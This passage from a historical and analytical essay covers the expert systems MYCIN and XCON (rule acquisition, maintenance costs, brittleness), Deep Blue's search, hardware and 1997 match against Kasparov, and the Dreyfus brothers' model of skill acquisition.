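MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. On this evidence, the quality of its advice does not seem to have been the obstacle. Yu and colleagues said they had not established whether practising physicians would accept the program, whether it would make any difference to patients, what it would cost, or who would be legally responsible. A hospital would need answers to all four questions before using the program on its patients, but a comparison of prescriptions on paper could not provide them.

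### Forward from an order

XCON went into regular use at DEC in January 1980. Customers could choose from many components, so most of the computers DEC sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked an essential part or combined parts that could not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which delayed production. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

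McDermott's report gives some of the program's rules in English, including several for power supplies. Suppose an order includes a unibus adaptor, a module that connects the computer to a channel for disk drives and other devices, but no power supply for it. An earlier rule has already put the adaptor in a cabinet. The program then goes through four steps:

1. The adaptor is in place and there is space for its power supply, but no supply is available. A rule for this situation adds one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.
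2. A supply is now available, so a general rule would put it in the cabinet. A more specific rule also applies, because a unibus adaptor needs an extra part called an H7101 regulator and the order does not contain one. The engine prefers specific rules to general ones, so it adds the regulator.
3. With a regulator available, another rule for unibus adaptors applies. It also takes precedence over the general rule, and it puts the supply and the regulator in the cabinet together.
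4. If no other module needs a power supply, the only rule left is one that ends this part of the task.

Each step XCON takes changes the facts, and these determine which rule applies next. An average order contained about 88 components and took about 1,000 steps. Working forward makes sense because the facts arrive with the order, and there are far too many possible finished computers to consider one by one, the way MYCIN considers diagnoses.

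McDermott had expected XCON to generate and test, as DENDRAL did, with some rules proposing an arrangement and others rejecting it if it went wrong. The testing rules turned out to be unnecessary. If the program dealt with the components in the right order and had enough knowledge at each step, every decision could stand, because it affected only parts of the computer that the program had not yet configured. Even experienced human configurers sometimes had to undo earlier work.

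The exception was fitting circuit boards into boxes. The boards had a preferred sequence but also had to fit the available space and power, and nobody knew how to guarantee that without some trial and error. XCON tried the best sequence first, then less good ones, and added another box if none of them fit. Out of 20 sample orders, 18 needed only one attempt and the other two needed three each.

McDermott wrote that at each step XCON "simply recognizes what to do", which sounds like the way the Dreyfus brothers describe know-how. But XCON recognised a situation only by checking conditions McDermott had typed in, and finding those conditions turned out to be the hard part.

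### Getting rules out of specialists

The "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" is researchers' term for the difficulty and cost of turning specialists' knowledge into explicit rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes software that Stanford's researchers built to help, some of it for programmers who interviewed specialists and some for specialists who would enter their own knowledge. McDermott got the knowledge through interviews and wrote an unusually frank account of the process.

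He began in December 1978 with a few days of training at DEC and two technical manuals. The specialists could easily describe the overall structure of the job, such as filling the main cabinet before working out the cables. Within each part, their instructions took the form "do y, unless z". So he asked what to do in a given situation, then pressed them for the exceptions. They assured him they had told him everything relevant.

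By April 1979 McDermott had a prototype of XCON with about 250 rules. It could handle simple orders but made many mistakes on complicated ones. The specialists who saw its output would "look at me strangely", he recalls, and ask how the program could have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once someone had explained them. In *The Formative Years*, a 1981 history of the project, McDermott says he had guessed that the prototype contained about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

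His solution was to show the specialists a specific mistake rather than ask for exceptions in the abstract. He asked what they would have done and how they would have known to do it. Sometimes the program already had the information it needed, and he could copy the faulty rule and add a condition to the copy. More often the program lacked that information, so he also had to write rules to collect it. This worked well, but only for mistakes that turned up in an order and that a specialist noticed.

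McDermott suspected that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes the conditions for an action very hard to recall when someone mentions only the action. On the Dreyfus view, there may be no stored list of conditions, and the specialist makes up a reason when asked for one. XCON's history fits either explanation. The specialists could see at once that an answer was wrong, and could usually say why, but they could not list the reasons beforehand. Either way, a project that interviews its specialists only once, before writing the program, will miss much of what they know.

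Many of the exceptions were also rare. When McDermott ran the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied to every order, but another third (leaving aside those that only printed the results) applied to none. He thought 200 orders would use nearly all the rules. Testing on a few cases can therefore leave much of such a program untested.

### How well XCON worked

DEC tested the program in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists checked the results in batches of ten, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 easily corrected mistakes. Ten were in details that the human configurers did not normally work out, so the count makes the program look worse than the people it was replacing. The specialists thought it would probably do a better job than people, who have lapses of attention.

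In regular use, XCON configured more than 300 further orders, and all but nine of the results were acceptable, or roughly 97 percent. A lecture note, Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and a total of 80,000 orders processed by 1986. McDermott's own figures are better evidence, because he explains how specialists checked the output.

Estimates of how much money XCON saved are much less certain. The Middlesex note puts the savings at $25 million a year. *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes, reports that DEC "asserted" savings of about $40 million a year. The notes are based on *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), an article by two DEC employees, Barker and O'Connor. The $40 million is DEC's own estimate of what its mistakes would otherwise have cost, and the notes do not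 explain how DEC arrived at it. They add that XCON had cost many millions of dollars to develop. DEC used the program for years and kept extending it, which is better evidence that the company found it worthwhile but does not show how much it saved.

### Ten thousand rules to maintain

In 1980 McDermott had good reason to claim that a rule-based program was easy to extend. He had divided XCON's rules into groups of about eight, each for one small part of the task, and changing one rule rarely affected rules outside its group. When DEC took over the program, it found that maintaining the rules still took a lot of work.

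Stephen Polit of DEC writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers DEC assigned to maintain XCON were not AI specialists, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. When DEC acquired a related program called XSEL, which helped sales staff draw up orders, it had to train another group because the first had no time to spare. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to maintain such systems.

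DEC kept introducing new products. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve changed rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
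| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

(The jump at the end is suspiciously large. DEC was rewriting XCON in a new language at the time, so the last two figures may not count quite the same thing.)

One rule from the Auckland notes shows why the work was so slow. It has fourteen conditions and five actions, and it decides whether a certain type of disk drive can go at the top of a certain type of cabinet. One condition excludes five named VAX models, and another excludes a cabinet called the h9643. If DEC introduced a new VAX model, it would not be on the list of exceptions, so the rule would apply to it by default. Someone would have to remember that the rule existed, work out whether it should apply to the new model, and then do the same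 for every other rule that mentioned computer models.

McDermott's way of correcting mistakes made this worse. Copying a rule and adding a condition to the copy fixes the immediate problem but leaves two rules to maintain. Because the engine chooses specific rules over general ones, the new exception can also silently replace what an older rule used to do. One person could keep most of this in mind with 750 rules, but probably not with 6,200. DEC created a new language, RIME, to try to make the rules easier to change.

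### Cases outside the rules

An expert system can also fail suddenly, often without warning, on cases its rules do not cover. Researchers call this brittleness. The first version of XCON, for example, configured simple orders correctly but complicated ones badly, and the specialists had to check the results to tell which configurations were correct.

DENDRAL could check its answers against a laboratory spectrum, but XCON had no simple test of whether a configuration was complete and correct. Judging a configuration took the same knowledge that the program used to produce it, so if a rule was missing, nothing else in the program was likely to detect the mistake. Working without tests or second attempts made XCON fast, but was safe only while its rules were complete.

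Other gaps were known in advance. XCON had no information about the room where the customer would put the computer, so it arranged the cabinets and devices in a line and could not work out the exact length of some cables. A person had to deal with those cables. A gap like this does much less harm than a missing rule, because people know they have to fill it.

Similarly, MYCIN could suggest only diseases that someone had described in its rules, so it might not have been able to give the right answer if a patient's stiff neck had some other cause. A physician can say that a case is unfamiliar and ask a colleague, but a program can do this only if someone has written rules for recognising such cases. Otherwise the user has to judge when to trust it, which would be especially hard for the doctors MYCIN was meant for, who had little experience of these infections.

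### Costs and expectations

Commercial enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s, partly for technical reasons. XCON needed constant attention from trained people, and each change became harder as the number of rules grew. These problems would have existed however sensibly companies had bought and sold the technology. But XCON was still doing its job in 1987, when half its rules were changing every year, and DEC responded to the maintenance problems by writing a successor.

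Other reasons had more to do with the market. Polit recalls that AI received much publicity from about 1982, partly because of XCON's success and partly because Japan had made AI the focus of a national computing project. American companies rushed to build their own expert systems, but few trained researchers were available, and even within DEC several groups were competing for them. One DEC group had to get its money from other departments, which favoured short projects with quick results over work that might have been more widely useful. Polit advised other companies to avoid inflated expectations. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, were already warning that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had themselves encouraged unrealistic hopes.

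XCON was also a misleading example for other companies. McDermott admits that he and his colleagues almost started with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components, and whose rules for combining them were less clear. He thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if they had. The VAX task was "a perfect size", large enough to be worth automating but small enough not to strain the available methods much. DEC also had an expensive problem to solve, thousands of similar orders, and specialists who could check the results. A company without these advantages would still have had to pay for the interviews, the training and the maintenance.

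These accounts do not show how much each cause contributed to the decline. The two kinds of cause probably reinforced each other, since a manager who expected to buy a finished system would have been especially unwilling to keep paying people to update its rules.

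## How Deep Blue chose a move

Unlike DEC's products, the rules of chess stay the same, and a program can check for itself whether a move is legal or a king is in checkmate. But chess has too many possible games to search them all, so Deep Blue used both shortcuts that Shannon had discussed. It searched selectively and scored positions before the end of the game.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

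Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. An evaluation function scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with higher numbers better for White:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 |
| B | +2 | +9 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth +3 to White and B is worth +2. White should therefore play A, since White would get the +9 only if Black blundered. Shannon described this procedure, which programmers call minimax because one player minimises the score and the other maximises it. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the comparison at every level.

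Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program examines the four positions in reading order. The first row gives A a value of +3. In the second row, Black's first reply to B gives +2. Since Black can choose that reply, B is worth at most +2, and White would play A whether the last position scored +9 or −9. The program therefore skips that position.

The order of the moves matters. If the program had started with B, it would have needed all four scores, because nothing it found along the way would have ruled A out. The best case is to examine the strongest move first every time. With 35 moves per turn and two plies, the program then has to look at all 35 replies to White's best move, but only one good reply to each of the other 34. That makes 69 positions instead of 1,225. At four plies, the best case is

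35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449

final positions instead of 1,500,625. In other words, perfect ordering lets a program search nearly twice as deep for the same effort.

Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, beginning with those where a low-value piece takes a high-value one, and then tried other moves, beginning at the centre of the board. This order was a guess, because the best move isn't known in advance. A bad guess slows the search but does not change its result.

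### Thirty processors and 480 chess chips

In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the machine they built at IBM. The 1997 version had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chips designed only for chess, 480 in all. One processor, the master, searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. These searched a little further and passed the new positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies, usually four or five in the middle of a game.

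The processors that searched near the root of the tree ran ordinary software, which the team could change freely and which kept a record of positions it had already examined. The chips that searched near the leaves had fixed circuits and kept no such record, but each could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Part of each chip represented the chessboard, with one cell for each square and wires connecting the cells along the lines on which pieces move.

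At full speed, 480 such chips would examine about a billion positions a second. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million in searches longer than a minute. Much of the difference arises because alpha-beta needs a score for the first move before it can tell which of the others it can cut short, so many chips have to wait. Some parts of the tree also turn out much larger than others, and the master could not always hand out work fast enough. From indirect evidence, Campbell and colleagues estimated the whole machine's efficiency at about 8 percent in tactical positions and 12 percent in quiet ones. It therefore searched about as fast as 40 to 60 chips working without waste.

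Newspapers usually gave a higher speed. The Independent had Deep Blue "calculating at 200 million moves a second", and *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a set of slides by the chips' designer, Hsu, also gives 200 million as the average. The later paper, which Hsu co-wrote, gives the more precise figures of close to 200 million in quieter positions and an average of about 100 million in tactical ones, where long sequences of threats and forced replies make the tree very uneven. Deep Blue's highest sustained speed during the match was 330 million. The 126 million figure is the best one for the match as a whole because it comes from the searches Deep Blue actually made.

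In three minutes, the usual time for a move, Deep Blue searched to an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each player. A full-width search considers every legal move down to that depth, except those that alpha-beta proves irrelevant. Without alpha-beta, 12 plies at 35 moves per turn would mean about 3.4 × 10^18 final positions, which would have taken Deep Blue around 850 years. With alpha-beta and perfect move ordering, it would have needed to examine about 3.7 billion, which would have taken half a minute. It actually examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, partly because its ordering was imperfect and partly because it spent much of its effort searching deeper than 12 plies.

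### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth can make a mistake that chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose it searches six plies and finds that its bishop is trapped and will be captured on the sixth. It then finds that it can first offer a pawn in a way that the opponent has to answer. Those two extra plies push the loss of the bishop to the eighth ply, beyond the search. The program calculates that giving up the pawn saves the bishop, so it plays the move. The bishop is still trapped on the program's next turn, and the program may give up another pawn to delay the loss again.

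One remedy is to continue the search past its normal limit until the position is quiet. Deep Blue's chips did this by following captures and certain checks before they scored a position. This also dealt with Shannon's problem of counting the pieces halfway through an exchange of queens. The extra search does not help with longer sequences, in which one player can delay an unavoidable loss with a series of threats.

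Searching every line more deeply would have taken too long, so the team decided to extend the search only along certain lines. One of their earlier machines, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master, and it was clear to the team that he had searched significantly deeper than the program. Strong players can calculate a long way ahead when most of the moves are forced. The team still wanted every line searched to a reasonable minimum depth as "insurance" against simple errors.

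Deep Blue's software looked for pairs of moves in which one player forces the other's reply. A reply counted as forced if it scored much better than all, or nearly all, of the alternatives. Ideally, the software would search two plies deeper for each such pair, so that delaying moves could not use up the search depth, but chess contains so many of these pairs that the search would practically never finish.

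Deep Blue gave credit, measured in quarters of a ply, to each pair of a forcing move and its reply, and the credit added up along the line. The only legal escape from check could earn two whole plies, while less forcing replies earned less. The program also looked for threats by letting one player pass. If that player then lost quickly, the other must have been threatening something.

Credit bought extra depth only when it went above a limit of 2. The program subtracted the limit from the credit and rounded up:

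- With a credit of 2.5, the excess is 0.5, which buys one extra ply.
- With a credit of 3.25, the excess is 1.25, which buys two.

It then deducted those plies from the credit, leaving 1.5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. A single check usually would not extend the search, but a series of checks and threats would. Each player had a separate credit, and when one player's credit was used for an extension, the other's was reduced by the same amount. Without this second deduction, the search could have gone on almost indefinitely in a line where both players kept finding forced moves.

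Selective searching let Deep Blue follow some lines much further than others. Campbell and colleagues tested a single-processor version on the position before White's 37th move in the second game of the 1997 match. They estimate that when the search was due to cover every line to 12 plies, its deepest lines reached between 29 and 39. Searching selectively reduced the full-width depth by about two plies. It made the horizon effect less common but could not remove it, because even the longest lines had to end.

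### Eight thousand features

When the search stopped following a line, the chip scored the position by adding up the values of the patterns it detected. It could recognise about 8,000 patterns. The simplest were particular pieces on particular squares. Others concerned trapped pieces, the safety of the king, or pawns with a clear path to the far end of the board. Some values depended on what else was on the board. For example, the king's safety counted differently once pieces had been captured.

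Each chip calculated the score in two stages. The first took one clock cycle and covered the factors that affected the score most, chiefly the pieces and their positions. The second took eleven more cycles and scanned the board one column at a time for subtler features. If the rough score from the first stage was sufficient, the chip skipped the second.

The treatment of rooks shows what it takes to turn chess advice into circuits. A rook moves in straight lines, so players like to put it on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in the way, where it can reach the enemy's back ranks. For each file, the chip first checks whether there is an enemy pawn on it. If there is none, it distinguishes four cases:

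- The rook can safely move to the seventh or eighth rank, deep in enemy territory.
- An enemy knight or bishop, guarded by a pawn, blocks the file.
- Enemy knights or bishops guard the seventh and eighth ranks.
- Other enemy pieces guard them.

If there is an enemy pawn on the file, the same part of the circuit records a different set of facts about what is in the way. The circuit uses the results to look up a number in a table and adds that number to the total. White's and Black's rooks have separate tables. A teacher could just say "put your rooks on open files", but Deep Blue's designers had to specify what counts as blocked, by what, and how many hundredths of a pawn each case is worth.

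Once the designers had made the chips, they could change the numbers but not the list of features. An earlier machine had been unable to recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, and the software patch the team wrote for this slowed the search and caused new errors. But additional features on the chip took no extra time to compute, whereas in an ordinary program each one slows the search and may make the program weaker. The designers could therefore include far more of them. They then had to set about 8,000 values, which was too many to adjust one by one, so a separate program set related values together at the start of each search. It did not run again further down the tree, so some values could be out of date in lines where, say, the players exchanged queens.

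### Why the team stopped working on speed

In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that he originally wanted to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. By the mid-1990s, he had concluded that speed might not be enough. Deep Thought could play at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, because a grandmaster who plays the same machine several times learns its weaknesses and exploits them.

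Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. That version had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied how it had played, won three of the other five games and drew two, and took the match 4–2.

For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and made each one somewhat faster. But they judged that the search was already good enough, and spent "the vast majority" of their time designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function, which had more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. They changed little of the code that divided the search among the processors, even though it wasted most of the machine's potential speed.

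Much of the new chess knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster. In 1996 he had beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0, which did much to convince the team to hire him. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report on the rematch by two computer scientists, he worked full-time on the project from August 1996. Other grandmasters also tested the machine, and an IBM researcher, Gerry Tesauro, apparently used a neural network to help tune the values.

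The team added several features to correct specific mistakes Deep Blue had made in the 1996 match and in practice games against Benjamin. McDermott had extended XCON in the same way, by showing specialists what the program got wrong. So although Deep Blue relied mainly on search, the team still had to get knowledge from experts. The later program AlphaZero largely removed that need by learning from games against itself.

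### The 1997 match

Kasparov and Deep Blue played the rematch in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, with each draw worth half a point.

| Game | White | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | He gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, and his pawns decided the game |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov resigned, and analysts later found a draw |
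| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | Kasparov had much the better position but gave up a pawn for too little |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | Kasparov was short of time and missed at least one win |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | Kasparov had the advantage, but Deep Blue forced a draw with repeated checks |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov made an opening mistake on move 7 and resigned after 19 moves |

Kasparov had prepared to play quietly and wait for positional mistakes, which was the usual advice for playing computers. He wrote afterwards that this worked perfectly in the first game and never again. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov lost the last game by accident, when he played two standard moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue replied with a knight sacrifice, which was already a well-known answer to the mistake.

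### The disputed second game

The argument is about moves 36 and 37 of the second game. Deep Blue, playing White, could have attacked two weak pawns with its queen (36.Qb6). Most observers expected it to, because computers of the time were known for taking material whenever they could. But taking both pawns would have let Kasparov advance a pawn of his own in the centre and bring his queen and bishop into play. Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead (36.axb5), then put its bishop in front of the central pawn (37.Be4). This left Kasparov without an active plan, and he lost the game.

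After the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. He said that only the best players in the world could have found its bishop move in the second game, and could not understand how the same machine had then missed an "easy" draw at the end. Kasparov had resigned that game in a position where he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks.

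Schaeffer and Plaat found nothing mysterious in this. They report that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, instead of the usual three. It was initially going to move its queen, but as the search went deeper, the score for that move fell below the expected level, so it kept searching for a better one. The search went deep enough to cover the consequences of the bishop move but fell a few plies short of the perpetual check. They point out that Kasparov missed the draw too. His argument can also support the opposite conclusion, since a grandmaster secretly helping the machine might have noticed the draw.

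The machine's logs cannot prove much by themselves. Kasparov asked for them and complained after the match that he still had not received a full set. IBM eventually put them on its website. In signed comments on Silver's (2015) article *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Benjamin says he had copies in 1997. He reportedly also said that, in the logs, every move Deep Blue played was its preferred choice just before it played it. Another reader objects that IBM could have altered the logs, and that only running the machine again would have settled the matter. IBM never arranged this, and even a rerun might have been inconclusive, because small timing differences among the chips could change how Deep Blue divided up its search and therefore which move it chose.

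Later chess programs provide better evidence, because IBM had no control over them. Silver reports that three leading programs of 2015, Houdini, Stockfish and Komodo, all choose 36.axb5. Komodo also rates the queen move as good for White if the bishop move follows it, so the choice that impressed everyone was less critical than it seemed. Because these programs were much stronger than Deep Blue, their agreement shows that a computer can find the move but not that Deep Blue did. An older program, Crafty, provides some further evidence. Corbit's *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* quotes a forum message reporting that one version of Crafty also preferred 36.axb5 after searching for 24 hours, while another version preferred the queen move.

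Cheating is very unlikely. Nobody has produced direct evidence of it, search programs find the same moves, and the mistake at the end is consistent with a machine that can only look a limited number of moves ahead. IBM could have prevented most of the suspicion by handing over the logs at once, because it was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor of the match, and it paid everyone who was supposed to be impartial. Kasparov's view softened within weeks, and he praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger".

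### What six games can show

The match proved that a machine built on search and a hand-made evaluation function could beat the world champion over six games. This matters to the argument over Hubert Dreyfus's views because one such result is enough to refute a claim that it could never happen. Finding out which player was stronger would have taken many more games.

A one-point margin in a six-game match is weak evidence of which player is better, as a rough calculation shows. If two equal players draw half their games, each will win about 39 percent of six-game matches, and 23 percent will be tied. If one player is slightly better, winning 30 percent of the games and losing 20 percent, that player will still lose about one match in four. Over both matches Kasparov outscored Deep Blue by 6.5 points to 5.5, though the 1997 machine was considerably better than the one he had beaten.

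The calculation also treats the games as independent, which they were not. Kasparov wrote that the second game "left a scar" and kept him from concentrating properly in the games that followed. A computer's play is not affected this way. One can count this as an advantage of the machine if the question is who wins matches, or as a reason to discount the result if the question is who finds better moves.

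Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but missed his chances. They also blamed his choice of openings, since he rarely played the ones he used in the two games he lost. After the last game, The Independent judged that Deep Blue had not played well enough in the first five to seriously threaten him. Neither judgment was based on a systematic comparison of the moves, and both were made when commentators still expected the human to be better. Schaeffer and Plaat also argued that Deep Blue had shown what it could do against only one player, which is harder to dispute. A champion with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given it more trouble.

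IBM did not accept Kasparov's challenge to a third match, and the full machine never played another. By 2006, chess software on ordinary desktop computers was decisively beating the strongest players in matches, including the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. By the time of Silver's article, a program running on a phone could outplay Deep Blue.

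## Dreyfus's account of how people become experts

Chess beginners usually learn the same values for the pieces that Shannon proposed for a computer. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought beginners play somewhat like a program, by applying rules to facts. But they argued that people stop doing this as they improve, so a grandmaster is not just a faster or better-informed beginner. Their account reverses a view they trace from Plato to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that learners start with particular cases and gradually work out more general rules.

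### The driver and the chess player

Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, follows two learners from their first lesson to expertise.

A novice has no experience, so the instructor picks out features that anyone can recognise and attaches rules to them. The driver learns to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. The chess player learns to exchange pieces whenever the captured pieces are worth more than the lost ones. Neither rule takes account of circumstances, so the car will stall if it is heavily loaded or climbing a hill, and a clever opponent will offer the chess player a piece as bait. Novices may care a great deal about doing well, but they have no emotional stake in the choice of action, because they are following a rule and can blame it if things turn out badly.

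An advanced beginner has seen enough real cases to notice things that nobody can define exactly. The driver can hear that the engine is straining, and can tell a drunk driver from an impatient one. The chess player can see that a king's defences are weak. Instructors can now teach maxims, such as "change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing" or "attack a weakened king's side". A maxim is useful only to someone who can already recognise what it refers to, such as the sound of a racing engine. The learner is still following instructions, though, and can stay detached while doing so.

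By the third stage, competence, learners notice too much and have no sense of what matters. They cope by choosing a plan, which determines what they attend to. A driver leaving a motorway considers speed, road surface and the need to hurry, decides the car is going too fast, and then has to choose between easing off the accelerator and braking. A chess player decides to attack the enemy king and concentrates on the pieces defending it, ignoring weaknesses elsewhere. Both would like a rule for choosing plans, but there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list. They have to choose without knowing whether the plan is right, and they feel responsible for the result. A skid leaves the driver shaken, and the chess player feels a mistake "in the pit of the stomach".

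Emotional involvement matters most at this point. The brothers believe that good feelings strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked, and bad feelings weaken those that failed, without the learner having to form a rule. They imagine a driver who barely avoids an accident while overtaking. A driver who responds by adopting a stricter rule about overtaking will stay timid and merely competent. One who feels the fright fully, without asking what went wrong, has a better chance of becoming an expert. Stuart Dreyfus recommends replaying one's performance step by step, but letting the mistakes sink in instead of analysing them.

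The main evidence for this comes from Patricia Benner's research on nurses. In *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an interview with Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), Hubert Dreyfus says that nurses who found their failures too painful to face treated the work as a business, never got beyond competence and burned out. Benner relied on interviews and observation, which can show that involvement and skill go together but not that one produces the other. Nurses who are good at the job may find it easier to stay involved.

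Proficient performers see immediately what matters and what to aim for, but still have to work out how to achieve it. The driver approaching a wet bend feels that the car is going too fast, then decides how hard to brake. The chess player, now a master, recognises that the position calls for an attack, then calculates how to carry it out. The brothers explain that there are fewer ways of seeing a situation than of responding to it, so people learn the responses later.

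An expert also sees what to do. The driver's foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount. A grandmaster sees the best move, and can play at five to ten seconds a move without getting much worse. According to the brothers, the expert's brain has divided what a proficient performer sees as one type of situation into many narrower ones, each with its own response. In one text they quote an estimate that a strong chess player can distinguish 50,000 types of position, and in another they quote 100,000. They write that an expert in a familiar situation does not solve problems and "does not even think".

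### Calculative and deliberative rationality

Dreyfus and Dreyfus define calculative and deliberative rationality in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a draft on Hubert's university website. Calculative rationality is the inferential reasoning that novices, advanced beginners and competent performers use to apply and improve their rules and theories. Experts use deliberative rationality when they have time to reflect. It is "detached, reasoned observation of one's intuitive, practice-based behavior", intended to challenge and perhaps improve an intuition without replacing it with action based purely on theory.

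A competent driver might ask which rule applies to a wet bend, whereas an expert asks whether the situation is what it seems. The brothers give "tunnel vision" as an example of what can go wrong. An expert's interpretation of one event affects how they see the next, so after several events their view may be very different from that of someone who began with an equally reasonable interpretation. Experts guard against this by looking for other ways to see the situation or by consulting people who disagree with them.

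The definition of calculative rationality does not mention proficient performers, although they too fall back on rules to decide what to do. The brothers are also inconsistent about whether experts calculate. In the draft, they suggest that experts rely on intuition instead of calculation even when reflecting. But *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018) quotes a passage from *Mind Over Machine* in which the brothers describe a chess master who "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by examining sequences of moves and judging the resulting positions intuitively.

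### How the account changed

The stages were different in the first version, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force. They were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The examples came from chess, flying and language learning, not driving. "Competence" meant being able to recognise things like a weakened king's side, an ability the brothers later assigned to the advanced beginner. The model did not yet include the anxious choice of a plan or give emotion a role in learning. Mastery meant moments of complete absorption in which an expert performs even better than usual. The brothers later dropped it, but *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) includes it as a sixth stage for highly motivated people.

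*Mind Over Machine* (1986), written for general readers, uses the later names. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986), a chapter in a philosophy collection, used the five steps to explain why particular expert systems had succeeded or failed. The online draft has the same main title, but its subtitle mentions the "dangers" of calculative rationality as well as its limits. The brothers wrote the draft about three years before the millennium and left it unfinished, with notes to themselves and long passages in square brackets. The definitions of the two rationalities are in one of the bracketed passages, so their wording may not have been final.

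The draft also loosely describes MYCIN as a program that takes blood-test results, such as the numbers of red and white cells, and works out which "blood disease" the patient has. MYCIN dealt with infections, and it relied on a doctor's answers to its questions as well as blood counts. The mistake makes the task sound more like reading numbers off a chart than it was, but the brothers' argument does not depend on it.

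### Socrates and the missing rules

In the Dreyfus brothers' retelling of Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, how to recognise a pious act. Euthyphro claims to know piety when he sees it, but he can only give examples from myth and cannot state the rule he uses. Socrates had the same trouble with craftsmen, poets and statesmen, and concluded that none of them knew anything. Plato thought that experts, at least in subjects like morality and mathematics, had learned the principles in an earlier life and forgotten them, and that a philosopher could help them remember.

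The brothers think Feigenbaum, the computer scientist behind DENDRAL, repeated Plato's mistake. Feigenbaum compared expertise to tying shoelaces. People first have to think about each step, but with practice the knowledge becomes "compiled", a term programmers use for translating a program into a form a computer can run directly. In his view, experts still follow the rules without thinking about them, so a knowledge engineer has to recover them. He admitted this was frustrating. When he suggested a rule, an expert would agree with it, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. At that point, Feigenbaum complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

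The brothers reply that special cases are exactly what an expert has learned. Their argument against expert systems then goes as follows:

1. Experts distinguish thousands of kinds of situation and respond to each from experience, without applying rules.
2. If someone asks them for their rules, they have to go back to the ones they learned as beginners.
3. A program can apply those rules faster and more accurately than a human beginner, but it lacks the experience that made the expert better than the rules.
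4. A system built this way is therefore "at best competent".

Euthyphro's failure to state a rule does not show who is right, because both theories predict it. An expert's own impression does not help much either, since following unconscious rules would feel the same as having none. The brothers acknowledged part of this in 1980, when they wrote that no argument in principle rules out the brain storing its experience as abstract rules. They objected that nobody had experimental evidence that it did.

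The second step has some support. In their 1980 report, the brothers cite research on judges who set bail and passed sentence. In a laboratory, the judges followed published guidelines. In their own courtrooms, they relied heavily on the recommendations of lawyers and probation officers. The guidelines were therefore a poor description of what the judges normally did. (Relying on other people's recommendations is not the kind of expertise the brothers had in mind, though.)

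But experts can state more than what they learned in school. The interviews for DENDRAL and XCON evidently recovered some knowledge that came from experience. The Dreyfus brothers could have made the more defensible claim that experts cannot state everything they know. That claim would leave open how good a program could become with the part they can state.

### What chess players see

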